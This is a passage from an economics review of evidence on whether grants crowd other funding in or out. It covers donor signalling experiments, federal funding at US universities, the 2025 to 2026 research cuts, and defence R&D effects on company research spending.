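A first gift can also attract other donors by giving them evidence that the recipient is good. Suppose 200 people would each give $10,000 to a research group they knew to be good and nothing to one they knew to be bad. When unsure, they give in proportion to the probability that the group is good. If they think a little-known group has a 30 percent chance of being good, they give $3,000 each, or $600,000 in total.

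A foundation that investigates its applicants then gives the group $1 million. Donors know that this foundation funds 80 percent of good applicants and 20 percent of bad ones. Out of 100 groups like this one, it would fund 24 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so a group with a grant has a 63 percent chance of being good (24 in 38). Gifts rise to about $1.26 million. Suppose also that the group's reduced need for money alone lowers gifts by $300,000. The table compares this group with one that donors already trusted.

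| | Little-known group | Trusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good, before the grant | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of being good, after the grant | 63% | 99% |
| Gifts gained from the signal | +$663,000 | +$74,000 |
| Gifts lost because the need is smaller | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Response per grant dollar | +0.36 | −0.23 |

The same grant from the same foundation attracts other funding to one group and displaces it at the other. A large gift would persuade other donors more than an announcement that the group is good, because charities and their backers both have an interest in exaggerating and a gift costs the giver money.

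### Seed money for a computer

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested first gifts in a real campaign for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households that had given to charity before, in six groups of 500, and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 percent of the price. At each level, they also promised one of the two groups a refund if the campaign missed its target.

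| Seed money | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $291 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $834 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $1,630 |

Between the lowest and highest levels, each extra dollar of seed money brought in another 79 cents, a response of +0.79.

The refund groups help to separate the two mechanisms. The response to seed money was +0.82 with a refund and +0.75 without one. If seed money worked only by removing the fear that others would hold back, it should have made no difference in the refund groups, whose donors would get their money back if the campaign failed. Gifts also rose steadily with the seed money, whereas the fixed-cost theory predicts a jump from nothing to the full price. List and Lucking-Reiley consider a quality signal the more promising explanation, although households may instead have taken the seed money as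 a hint about how much to give.

The +0.79 figure excludes fundraising costs. After paying for refunds, postage, labour and the mailing list, the centre had lost more than $1,000, although first-time mailings usually do worse. The experiment also had no group without seed money, and List and Lucking-Reiley expect gifts to fall again as the seed approaches the full price.

### Lead gifts, matching and a famous name

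A large donor can give money outright or offer to match what others give. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, compared the two approaches using letters from the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for music workshops for disadvantaged children. An anonymous donor had offered €60,000. Four groups of about 3,750 operagoers received letters that differed in one paragraph.

| What the letter said | Share who gave | Average gift | Given per letter |
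|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a lead donor | 3.7% | €74.30 | €2.79 |
| Lead donor gives €60,000 | 3.5% | €132.00 | €4.62 |
| Lead donor adds 50 cents per euro | 4.2% | €101.00 | €4.21 |
| Lead donor adds €1 per euro | 4.2% | €92.30 | €3.85 |

News of the lead gift raised the average gift by more than three quarters but did not increase the number of people who gave. Matching did worse than announcing the lead gift alone. At both match rates, people gave about 20 cents less per euro of matching money than those who had only heard about the lead gift. They seem to have treated the match as a substitute for part of their own gift.

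The amount a lead gift attracts per euro depends on how many people hear about it. The announcement added €1.84 per letter, or about €6,900 over the 3,770 letters that carried it. On a gift of €60,000, that is a response of +0.12. The opera sent 25,000 letters in total, and if all of them had carried the announcement and worked equally well, the response would have been about +0.76. A response driven by a signal is therefore hard to apply to another setting, where the same gift may reach far more or far fewer donors.

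Matching does suit some donors. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck describes a later experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. Matching raised total giving by 37 percent, apparently because poor donors are much more sensitive to the price of giving.

If a lead gift works as a signal, it should matter who gives it. Karlan and List (2012) tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* with TechnoServe, an antipoverty charity that offered to match gifts two to one. Some letters named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor and others left the donor anonymous. The named match raised more money, especially from people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supports.

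A second experiment compared the Gates match with a letter that offered no match. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the share of people giving rose by 80 percent, from 0.5 percent to about 0.9 percent. The average gift did not change, but people who had heard about the match were more likely to give again. This comparison combines the effects of the name and the match, so the first experiment is the better test of signalling. Karlan and List do not rule out other explanations for that experiment's result, such as some people liking to be associated with the Gates Foundation.

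### Do gifts move grants as well?

Garth Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* tests for signaling in the tax returns of about 29,000 American social service charities from 1998 to 2003. It estimates both how private gifts respond to government grants and how government grants respond to private gifts. In the 2009 version, most estimates of the response of private gifts to government grants lie between +0.15 and +0.30.

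Heutel's calculation holds fundraising constant, so it should be compared with Andreoni and Payne's +0.04, which measures only donors' own reaction, not with their total of −0.76. Neither Heutel's estimate nor the +0.04 means that a charity's total gifts rise after a grant.

Heutel's best evidence for signalling is that crowding in fades as charities age. In the main estimate, an extra dollar of grants brings a brand-new charity 96 cents in donations, and this effect falls by about 2.5 cents a year, reaching zero at around 38 years. The pattern is more believable than the exact numbers, because the model assumes a straight-line decline and the instruments (mainly state-level welfare payments, much like Payne's) predict grants and fundraising too weakly to give reliable estimates. Heutel also found that only the current year's grants mattered, which fits signalling poorly, since donors who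 learned from a grant that a charity was good should still give more years later.

The opposite question is whether governments cut their grants when private donors give more. In the simplest theory they should, dollar for dollar, because a government that cares only about total funding has the same reason to give less as a donor does. In global health, many people fear that the Gates Foundation's large grants lead governments to spend less of their own money.

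Heutel used membership dues as an instrument for private gifts, because dues tend to be higher at charities with many supporters but pay for members' benefits rather than charitable work. The main estimate is −0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to +1.6. Estimates from other versions of the analysis range from −1.93 to +0.67. A philanthropist therefore cannot use these data to predict whether a government will cut its funding, maintain it or add to it.

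### Where to expect crowding in

A grant is most likely to attract other donors when the recipient is new, small or little known and has a distinct project. Such a project often has start-up costs that nobody has yet covered, and other donors have the most to learn from someone else's grant. Even then, the lottery study supports starting from the assumption that other giving will stay roughly unchanged, unless there is a specific reason to expect more. For example, the project may be close to its funding threshold, or many donors may hear about the grant and trust whoever made it.

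Neither effect is likely when an established charity receives money for its ordinary work, because donors already know the charity and its start-up costs are in the past. It may well fundraise less once the grant arrives. For such a charity, the corrected American and Canadian estimates, which run from about −0.5 to nearly −1, are a better guide.

Signals should also have little effect on funders who investigate recipients themselves. Canadian foundations gave less to charities that had won government grants, and managers of pooled funds in AI safety, whose job is to assess applicants, may also learn little from another funder's decision. But wealthy donors are not necessarily well informed. Levin, Levitt and List, in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, found in an experiment with more than 5,000 wealthy university donors that signals of a programme's quality influenced their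 giving, while the price of giving mattered little.

A signal may also attract money that would otherwise have gone to other projects in the same field. The seed-money, opera and TechnoServe studies each measured only what one campaign received, and the people who responded most strongly to the Gates name were already giving to similar charities. Such a shift could still be worthwhile if the signal was accurate and the money moved to a better charity. A first gift that gets a project past its fixed cost seems more likely to bring new money into a field, because donors waiting for the project to become viable may have had no similar one to support.

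## Federal grants and other funding at US universities

At an American research university, the federal government, companies, foundations and the university itself may all fund work in the same laboratory. Studies of these universities are therefore the closest evidence on how research funders affect one another. In the main estimates, each extra federal dollar comes with 10 to 33 cents more from other sources. When federal money falls, private funders replace part of the loss, but the resulting research is more often patented and less often published.

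### Life sciences funding from 1998 to 2006

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009), in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, followed 272 universities through this period and up to 2006. The average university spent $47 million a year of federal money on life sciences research and $28.5 million from all other sources, including companies, foundations, state and local governments, and its own funds.

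A good reputation attracts every kind of funder to a university, so Blume-Kohout and colleagues used an instrument to isolate the effect of federal funding. NIH consists of separate institutes for cancer, eye disease, ageing and so on, and Congress sets most of their budgets individually. The researchers predicted each university's later NIH funding from the mix of institutes that funded it in 1997 and the growth of those institutes' budgets.

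Suppose two universities each received $10 million from NIH in 1997, one entirely from the cancer institute and the other entirely from the eye institute. If Congress raises the cancer institute's budget by 50 percent and the eye institute's by 20 percent, the universities can expect $15 million and $12 million. If other funding then grows by $1 million more at the first university than at the second, the response is $1 million divided by the $3 million difference in expected NIH funding, or +0.33.

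The study's actual estimate was also +0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about +0.18 to +0.48. The instrument predicts federal funding very well, with an F-statistic of 244, compared with about 2 and 7 in the American charity studies. Using the instrument also changes the estimate much less than it did for charities. Without it, comparing each university with itself over time gives +0.31.

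The instrument would fail if Congress favoured institutes whose fields were attracting private money anyway. Blume-Kohout and colleagues checked this by counting the drugs that companies took into clinical trials, and found no link between that count and the corresponding institute's budget in the same year. They also found that federal life sciences money had almost no effect on non-federal funding in other fields, with the largest effect, in the social sciences, at less than 2 cents per dollar.

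The response was larger at universities with less of a research reputation.

| Type of university | Response per federal dollar |
|---|---|
| Ranked in the national top 50 | +0.19 |
| All others | +0.46 |
| Grants PhDs in science or engineering | +0.32 |
| Does not grant them | +1.05 |
| Top third by federal funding in 1998 | +0.21 |
| Middle third | +0.54 |
| Bottom third | +0.91 |

Either a quality signal from federal grants or fixed costs would produce this pattern. Fixed costs matter because a small college's first large grant may pay for equipment that a big medical school already owns. Blume-Kohout and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. Some of the figures are imprecise, and the +0.91 is significant only at the 10 percent level.

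The overall result depends on measuring funding in dollars. The corrected estimate was no longer significant when Blume-Kohout and colleagues used percentages instead, for the 179 universities with every kind of funding in every year. They object that this version drops the small universities where a signal should matter most. Dropping them cannot fully explain the change, because 93 percent of the 179 grant PhDs, and the response in dollars at PhD-granting universities was a clear +0.32. Estimates in dollars give more weight to the largest universities, so a few of them may account for much of the result.

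The later journal version, *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2015), reports a response of +0.26 for the years when the NIH budget was doubling, which it contrasts with the more competitive years that followed. The estimate comes from a period of unusually rapid growth, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when budgets are flat or falling.

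### The university's own contribution

Some of this crowding in may reflect the terms of federal grants rather than the choices of other funders. The survey behind the estimate counts a university's own spending as non-federal money. Some federal programmes require the university to pay part of a project's cost, and many grants cover only part of the overhead, such as buildings and administration. If a $1 million grant obliges a university to add $200,000, non-federal funding rises by $0.20 per federal dollar even if no company or foundation contributes.

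Universities spend a lot of their own money alongside federal grants. *How the American Research University Survives* (Brown and Guile, 2026) reports that universities' internal research funding rose from 38 cents per federal dollar in 2013 to 46 cents in 2023. These are averages, so they do not measure how much universities add when they receive one more federal dollar. But if universities added even 33 cents, their own money would account for the entire estimate, and outside funders would not have responded.

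Money that a university adds is still extra funding for research, but it has a cost elsewhere. Universities spent $8 billion more on research in 2023 than in 2013, and Brown and Guile say this increase contributed to rising tuition. A foundation estimating whether its grants will attract other donors should leave out the university's own money.

### Companies, nonprofits and states separately

*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) leaves out universities' own spending, partly because universities differ in what they report as their own. It uses a newer version of the same national survey, which lists nonprofit funders separately, and follows 3,460 departments at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. All the departments received federal money every year.

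The reported estimates are elasticities, which can be roughly converted into dollars using each source's share of funding. In the data, the federal government paid for 63 percent of academic research, while companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments each paid for 5 to 6 percent.

| Source of funding | Elasticity | Response per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.468 | about +0.04 |
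| Nonprofits | 0.411 | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| State and local governments | 0.217 | about +0.02 |
| All three | | about +0.10 |

Funding from companies and nonprofits changes by only a few cents for each dollar of federal funding because the federal government spends more than ten times as much as either.

Lanahan and colleagues' example for life sciences departments at public universities gives the same result. An extra $224,000 of federal money comes with $8,900 from companies and $12,800 from nonprofits, or about 10 cents per dollar. Blume-Kohout and colleagues estimated 41 cents per dollar for life sciences at public universities. The studies cover different years and use different methods, and the larger figure also includes state money. Even so, the universities' own spending is an obvious possible explanation for much of the gap.

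The +0.10 is uncertain, and Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money caused the increases. Their instruments are the same department's funding in earlier years, which cannot rule out that a department with a rising reputation may attract every kind of funder for several years in a row. The estimates also failed a standard test of whether the instruments are valid, although the test is unreliable with as many instruments as they used.

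Another problem is that they replaced each zero with $1, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. Departments that received nothing from a given source made up 30 to 40 percent of the observations. On the scale they used, going from $1 to $50,000 counts as more than twice the change from $50,000 to $5 million. The elasticities may therefore depend heavily on which departments won their first small grant from a company or foundation. Blume-Kohout and colleagues had tried similar replacements in their own data and found that the results depended strongly on the number they chose.

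The effect also varies by field. Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect in mathematics and computer science as a whole, but large elasticities in the best-funded quarter of those departments, 1.06 for nonprofit funding and 1.21 for company funding. The federal government pays for 74 percent of research in these fields. If companies fund about 5 percent, as they do across all fields, an elasticity of 1.21 means about 8 cents more company money per additional federal dollar.

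### Gifts from alumni

Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, examined every private gift to one large public university between 1938 and 2012. When the university won grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of science outside medicine, it received more gifts, but the average gift was smaller. Other federal research money had no visible effect on the number or average size of gifts.

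These two effects change the total in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people each give $200, or $200,000 in all. If a grant brings in 5 percent more gifts and lowers the average gift by 5 percent, the university receives 1,050 gifts of $190, or $199,500. The finding is therefore compatible with a small gain, a small loss or no change in total donations.

The average gift could fall even if every regular donor gave the same as before, because news of a grant may attract new donors who give less. Gannaway and colleagues did find that previous and new donors responded differently. The contrast between NSF grants and other federal money is harder to explain if donors are reacting to the university's reduced need, since a dollar from any agency reduces that need equally. It would make more sense if NSF grants were better publicised or more prestigious.

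Blume-Kohout and colleagues cite a much larger estimate of 64 to 68 cents in private donations per federal research dollar for the years after 1980. The estimate covers all gifts to a university, including those for buildings and scholarships, so it does not measure how much more donors give to research.

### Researchers whose fields lost federal money

Governments sometimes cut research funding because they expect private money to replace it. In 2004 the US government cut its defence research agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing rising corporate funding as one reason. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) open *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this case, then test what happens to researchers after such cuts.

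Babina and colleagues used payment records for every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, which show who worked on each grant and who paid for it. They linked these people to patents, publications in biomedical journals, and tax records that show who joined a new company. Federal programmes have code numbers, many of which correspond to a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. The researchers looked for codes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. They found 61 and compared them with 210 codes that never had such a drop.

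The study counts a researcher as affected if more than half of her funding had come from one of the 61 codes before the cut. This gave about 1,300 affected people and 16,700 others, including students and staff. It compares how the two groups' funding and output changed, controlling for anything that affected a whole department in a given year.

This design works only if the cuts had causes other than a field running out of good ideas. Babina and colleagues give several reasons to think they did. The money usually came back within three years, and interviews suggested that agencies often cut one programme arbitrarily to pay for an increase in another. Patents and start-ups in the same fields outside universities did not change after the cuts. The effects were also concentrated among researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who were more likely to need new money when the cuts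 came.

Although the programmes recovered, the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower.

| After a federal cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Private funding, all fields | +15% (not significant) |
| Private funding, fields where it is common | +29% |
| Total funding | −14% |

Other money replaced about 38 cents of each federal dollar lost. Federal grants made up about 80 percent of the average researcher's funding, so losing 28 percent of them would have lowered total funding by about 22 percent with no replacement. Total funding fell by 14 percent, so other money made up 8 of the 22 percentage points. The replacement rate is below half, even though total funding fell by half as much as federal funding in percentage terms, because federal grants were only part of the total.

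Starting from private funding gives a much lower figure of 9 cents per lost dollar. Private funding made up about 13 percent of the average researcher's money, so a 15 percent rise in it adds only about 2 percent to the total. The two calculations disagree because the study estimates average percentage changes across researchers, which do not add up the way dollars do. The private share of researchers' funding rose by just 3 percentage points, which fits the lower figure better.

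Private funders thus replaced between 10 and 40 cents of each lost federal dollar, a response of −0.1 to −0.4 (negative because private funding rose when federal funding fell). Replacement was probably greater in fields where companies and foundations already paid for research, although the 29 percent increase there is only marginally significant.

### Replacement money and different research

The cuts also reduced the researchers' publications by about 15 percent, mainly in basic research, where publications fell by 26 percent, and in the most influential journals. But publications that were later cited by patents rose by 29 percent. The chance that a researcher would patent something in a given year roughly doubled, while the chance that she would join a brand-new technology company fell by about 80 percent.

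The last two effects are smaller than they sound because both events are rare. In an average year, about 2 in 1,000 researchers patented something, and about 2 in 1,000 joined a new technology company. Among the 1,300 affected people, the changes amount to about three more patent holders and two fewer start-up founders or employees a year. The 15 percent fall in publications is no longer statistically significant when the calculation allows for researchers in the same department or field having similar outcomes, though the fall in basic and influential publications remains.

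The rise in patents suggests that the source of the money mattered as well as the amount, since a loss of money alone should have reduced every kind of output. Babina and colleagues point to the contracts that companies sign with universities. In one, with a New York medical school, the company owned the results and could treat them as confidential. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did when they built Google on a search algorithm from a federally funded project at Stanford. More than 40 percent of the company-owned patents in the study belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

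The response per dollar can therefore understate what is lost when a funder withdraws. Suppose a government cuts $1 million from open research and companies respond by spending $300,000 more on confidential work in the same laboratories. The response is −0.3 and total funding falls by $700,000, but open research loses the full $1 million. Conversely, if new public money displaces $300,000 of confidential company work, open research still gains $1 million.

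How much this matters depends on who provides the replacement funding. The private money in the study includes grants from nonprofits as well as companies, and a foundation may want open publication as much as the government does. The additional patents tended to receive few citations from later patents, so the shift towards patenting does not seem to have produced many important inventions.

### Why growth and cuts give different answers

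The estimates from periods of growth are positive and the estimate from cuts is negative. One reason may be that Blume-Kohout and colleagues added up all the non-federal money at a university, whereas Babina and colleagues followed individuals. Suppose a drug company spends a fixed $100,000 a year on contracts at one university. A chemist there loses her federal grant, competes harder and wins a contract that would have gone to a colleague. Her records show private money replacing federal money, but the university receives no more private money than before.

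The studies also differ in which funding they count. The growth estimates include universities' own contributions, which tend to rise with federal grants and so make those estimates more positive. Babina and colleagues count university money separately, so it does not affect their estimate of private funding.

Timing could also matter. When budgets grow for years, universities build laboratories and hire staff, and so become more attractive to companies and foundations. Immediately after a sudden cut, researchers still have their equipment and reputations, and they have staff to pay, so they look for money elsewhere. Outside funders can treat a grant as evidence of good work, but they have no reason to think less of a researcher who loses money in an arbitrary cut to a whole programme. On this account, private money would replace part of a loss at first but might decline later as laboratories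 shrink.

Babina and colleagues also studied 27 temporary increases in federal funding of at least 40 percent, after which researchers published more and patented less. This is roughly the reverse of what happened after cuts, which suggests that individual researchers switch between federal and private money in both directions. The result counts against a difference between growth and cuts, so the difference between individuals and whole universities is probably the more important explanation, although 27 increases are too few to be sure.

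A funder supporting a single researcher should expect the grant to replace some money the researcher would have raised elsewhere, because people who do not get one grant apply for others. Blume-Kohout and colleagues cite research by Jacob and Lefgren in which winning an NIH grant raised a scientist's publications only modestly, perhaps because unsuccessful applicants found money from other sources. A funder expanding support for a whole field is more like NIH between 1998 and 2003, and could expect a small positive response from outside funders, closer to +0.1 than to +0.3, when the universities' own money is excluded.

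### The 2025 and 2026 cuts

The Trump administration began terminating and freezing federal research grants in early 2025. Grant Witness, which tracks the cuts, estimated that they had affected nearly 5,800 NIH grants by August 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*). Court orders and settlements helped restore about 4,550 of these grants, and universities had lost more than $500 million.

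Total funding fell much less than these numbers suggest. According to the government, NIH provided $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, slightly more than the year before. The administration then proposed to cut federal funding for basic and applied research by 37 percent, but in January 2026 Congress passed a nearly flat budget. Foundations were therefore responding partly to cancelled grants and partly to a much larger proposed cut that did not take effect.

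Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) describes what several of them did.

| Foundation | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation | $55 million | About 400 postdoctoral researchers at 30 universities |
| Simons Foundation | $45 million | Three years' pay for 55 new faculty in New York state |
| Simons Foundation | $33.7 million | Larger budgets for two existing programmes |
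| Research Corporation for Science Advancement | $0.8 million | 11 researchers with lost or delayed funding |

The Kavli Foundation also planned to increase its fellowships for scientists with disrupted work from 5 to as many as 20. In a survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, an association of research funders, nearly 80 percent of respondents said they were changing their grantmaking or considering it.

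The amounts in the table add up to about $135 million, but this total doesn't measure how much foundations increased their giving in response to the cuts. The Moore Foundation's $55 million was part of the $210 million or more that it spent on science in 2025, and some of it might have gone to other scientists in a normal year. The Research Corporation gives away about $11 million a year, so its emergency grants may have come out of its usual budget. The Simons faculty money covers three years. Dividing $135 million by the $500 million in lost NIH grants would also be meaningless, because much of the foundation money goes to fields such as physics and mathematics that NIH hardly funds.

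In 2023, the latest year for which Physics Today gives national figures, US universities and nonprofit research institutes spent nearly $115 billion on basic and applied research. Foundations and other nonprofits paid for about 15 percent of this directly, or $17 billion. The share rises to about 21 percent when income from older gifts, mostly through university endowments, is included. These figures are too early to show how foundations' total spending has changed since.

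These figures show why foundations say they cannot replace the government. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". The federal government provides about half of the funding, or $57 billion. If the proposed 37 percent cut had fallen evenly, these institutions would have lost about $21 billion a year, and nonprofits would have had to more than double their direct spending to replace it.

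Foundations also fund different work than the federal government does. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) reports that philanthropy and endowment income paid for almost 30 percent of research at leading universities, but that the money was concentrated in applied medical research and at a few institutions. Some donors fill gaps. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave more money to a telescope array that searches for signs of extraterrestrial life after California and the federal government cut their funding for it. Others add to fields that already have plenty of funding, as when the industrialist David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 million for cancer research. If the federal government made broad cuts, philanthropy would therefore probably replace the money unevenly, with some fields recovering most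 of their losses and others almost nothing.

Philanthropic funding might not last. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas whose work depends mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that federal agencies renew grants for good work, while foundations tend to move on once an idea has proved itself.

Company money is harder to track. Deng interviewed Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who was approaching defence and car companies as well as foundations. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer in San Diego, had drawn on royalties and discretionary company funds, but his team still shrank from 18 people to 12. These are individual cases, and Stone's shows only that he was seeking private money. The clearest measured change is in PhD admissions, which fell by 15 percent in 2026 at 55 major research universities, after a substantial fall the year before. Any money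 private funders contributed was not enough to keep up the number of new researchers.

Federal cuts could also make some philanthropy less worthwhile. *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), a Universities Research Association forum report written with the help of AI, describes a long-standing arrangement in which foundations pay for early, risky work and the government pays to expand what succeeds. At Arizona State University, for example, donors funded the first stage of a compact X-ray laser, and the results attracted much larger federal grants. Speakers at the forum said the arrangement was under strain. A foundation that no longer expects the government to take over a successful project may decide not to start it, or may have to keep paying for it and start fewer new ones.

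## Military research budgets, company research and scientists' pay

Defence accounted for 57 percent of government-funded research in the United States in 2016, or about $78 billion. Governments change their military research budgets mainly because of wars, threats and elections, so economists can use these changes to study how companies' own research spending responds to public money. In the two main studies, companies spend roughly 60 to 70 cents more on research for each extra public dollar. But both studies measure only spending, and other evidence suggests that part of the increase raises scientists' pay rather than paying for more research.

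### Company research in 26 countries

Moretti and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2025, used data from 1987 to 2009 on 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They estimated how the research that companies paid for themselves changed in the year after a change in the research that companies carried out with government money. Neither figure includes research in universities or government laboratories.

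Governments may favour thriving or struggling industries, and either would bias a simple comparison. To avoid this, Moretti and colleagues built their instrument by splitting each country's total defence research budget among industries using shares from the United States and France instead of the government's actual allocation. Only those two countries had detailed records, and the one whose mix of patents was closer to the country's own got more weight.

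Suppose these shares are 30 percent for aerospace and 1 percent for textiles. If a country raises its defence research budget from $10 billion to $12 billion, predicted defence research rises from $3 billion to $3.6 billion in aerospace and from $100 million to $120 million in textiles. The study uses only the part of government funding that these predictions explain, and compares the same industry across countries. Aerospace companies everywhere face similar changes in technology in a given year, but their governments' military budgets changed very differently. American defence research fell from over 0.8 percent of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45 percent in 2001, then rose to 0.59 percent by 2008. Germany kept shrinking its military after 2001, while Japan increased its military research in response to North Korean missile tests in the late 1990s.

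In the published study, 10 percent more government-funded research brings 5 to 6 percent more private research. The 2020 draft's preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.12 to 0.92). Older figures still circulate, including 4.3 percent from the first draft, cited by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2019), and 4 percent in a column on the LSE blog.

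French records are more detailed, showing which companies received public research money, how much and from which ministry. The usable data cover 12,539 companies between 1980 and 2015. A comparison across 195 narrowly defined French industries gives an elasticity of 0.346, which is not statistically distinguishable from the OECD result. Moretti and colleagues also found crowding in among the individual companies that received the money.

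### What the instrument assumes

The instrument works only if defence budgets affect companies' own research through government research funding alone. Expected weapons sales are the most obvious threat to this assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, an American aircraft maker might have expected more orders and spent more on research even without a research contract.

If expected sales explained the result, military purchases and wages unrelated to research should also have predicted company research. Moretti and colleagues found that they did not, but do not rule out that expected sales play some role.

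A change of government could also bias the estimate. Spain's defence research grew sharply after a conservative party took office in 1996, and such a government might help companies in other ways at the same time. The estimate changed little when the researchers controlled for the governing party's politics, business taxes or tax credits for research. It also does not depend on including either of the two countries that supplied the industry shares, since it is 0.564 without the United States and 0.544 without France.

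A more serious weakness is that the instrument varies mostly between countries and years, and little between industries in the same country. When Moretti and colleagues tried to control for everything that happened in a country in a given year, the instrument became too weak to use. The main estimate therefore relies on GDP, the industry's output and a straight-line trend for each country to account for whatever else changed along with the defence budget. Allowing the trends to curve raises the elasticity from 0.52 to 0.78. The instrument is also only just strong enough by the usual standard, with F-statistics between 10 and 15. The evidence for crowding in is good, but its exact size is less certain than the narrow range of "5 to 6 percent" suggests.

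### Defence research in US states

Comparing states within one country avoids much of this difficulty, because national events affect every state in the same year. Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2020), in *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1968 to 2017 to see whether private research grew faster in states where defence research grew faster.

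Their instrument relies on differences, stable for decades, in how much each state gains when the national defence research budget grows. California's funding, for example, rises far more than Michigan's. The researchers estimated each state's usual sensitivity to the national budget and used only the change in funding that this sensitivity predicts. New Mexico received an unusually large increase during the military build-up of the 1980s. The instrument excludes the unusual part of that increase, which may have had local causes that also affected private research. It predicts defence funding much better than the OECD instrument does, with F-statistics between 78 and 115.

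| Change measured over | Elasticity of private research | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.095 | No |
| 3 years | 0.066 | No |
| 4 years | 0.138 | At the 10% level |
| 5 years | 0.109 | At the 5% level |

Pallante and colleagues convert the four- and five-year results into 57 to 72 cents of private research per defence dollar. They suggest that companies respond slowly because research projects and their managers' appointments typically last three to five years. However, the two-year estimate is similar to the five-year one but less precise, so the data do not clearly show that the response takes four years to appear. The five-year estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about $1.10.

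The defence department often buys the products that its research contracts lead to, so here too some companies may have spent their own money in the hope of winning a production contract. Adding military purchases to the calculation lowers the four-year elasticity from 0.138 to 0.117, which is no longer statistically significant, and the five-year elasticity from 0.109 to 0.096. Most of the estimated response remains, but a public funder that will never buy the finished product might see a smaller one.

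### The response in dollars

The elasticity for the OECD countries is about four times the one for US states, but the responses in dollars can be similar because companies outspend the government by different amounts. For example, Moretti and colleagues estimate that the $3,026 million of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1,948 million of additional private research, a response of +0.64. The table compares this with the state estimates and with conversions of the French elasticity based on total spending in the French data.

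| Where | Elasticity | Private spending per public dollar or euro | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace | 0.518 | about 1.2 | +0.64 |
| French aerospace, rail and shipbuilding | 0.346 | about 2.1 | +0.74 |
| US states | 0.11 to 0.14 | about 5.2 | +0.57 to +0.72 |
| All French industries | 0.346 | about 8.6 | +3.0 |

The last figure is hard to believe, because it means that companies add €3 of their own for every public euro. The same conversion from elasticities to money gives even stranger results elsewhere. In Japan and Switzerland, governments pay for less than 2 percent of the research that companies carry out, so an elasticity of 0.518 would imply more than $25 of private money per public dollar. The responses for aerospace are more credible because governments pay for a large part of aerospace research. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) skips the conversion and wrongly presents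 the elasticity of 0.52 as 52 cents for every dollar.

Even the aerospace figure is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the elasticity translates into a range from about +0.15 to +1.14. The figure of $1,948 million also seems to assume that every public dollar attracts the same amount, so it is a better guide to the effect of a modest budget change than to what would happen if the government stopped funding aerospace research.

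The close agreement between the American aerospace and state figures is probably partly luck. When Pallante and colleagues used a model like that of Moretti and colleagues, without a separate trend for each state, their elasticities rose to about the same level as in the OECD study. With about five private dollars for each defence dollar, those elasticities would imply a response above +2. Pallante and colleagues prefer their lower estimates because states' research was already growing at very different rates. A response of around +0.6 is reasonable for industries that do a lot of defence work, but the evidence is also consistent with a response half or twice as large.

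### Effects in other countries

Moretti and colleagues found that when a government funds more research in an industry, companies in that industry abroad also spend more on research. More public research funding for the American chemical industry, for instance, raises private research spending in both the American and German chemical industries.

Foreign companies may be using the new knowledge or hiring people who gained experience on the publicly funded projects. They may also be spending more to keep up with their competitors. The estimates cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters because companies racing one another may duplicate work, which would make the extra research less valuable.

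The result suggests that a response measured in one country understates the worldwide increase in private spending. If American money raises research in Germany, the main comparison also understates what that money did in America, because the German companies used as a control group are also affected by it. Governments may also respond to each other's spending. If a German subsidy leads France to subsidise its own companies, the estimate includes the effect of the French subsidy.

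### Higher pay for scientists and engineers

All these figures measure spending, most of which is pay, so part of any increase may reflect higher salaries rather than more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data on scientific workers' pay and found that federal research spending raised it significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence.

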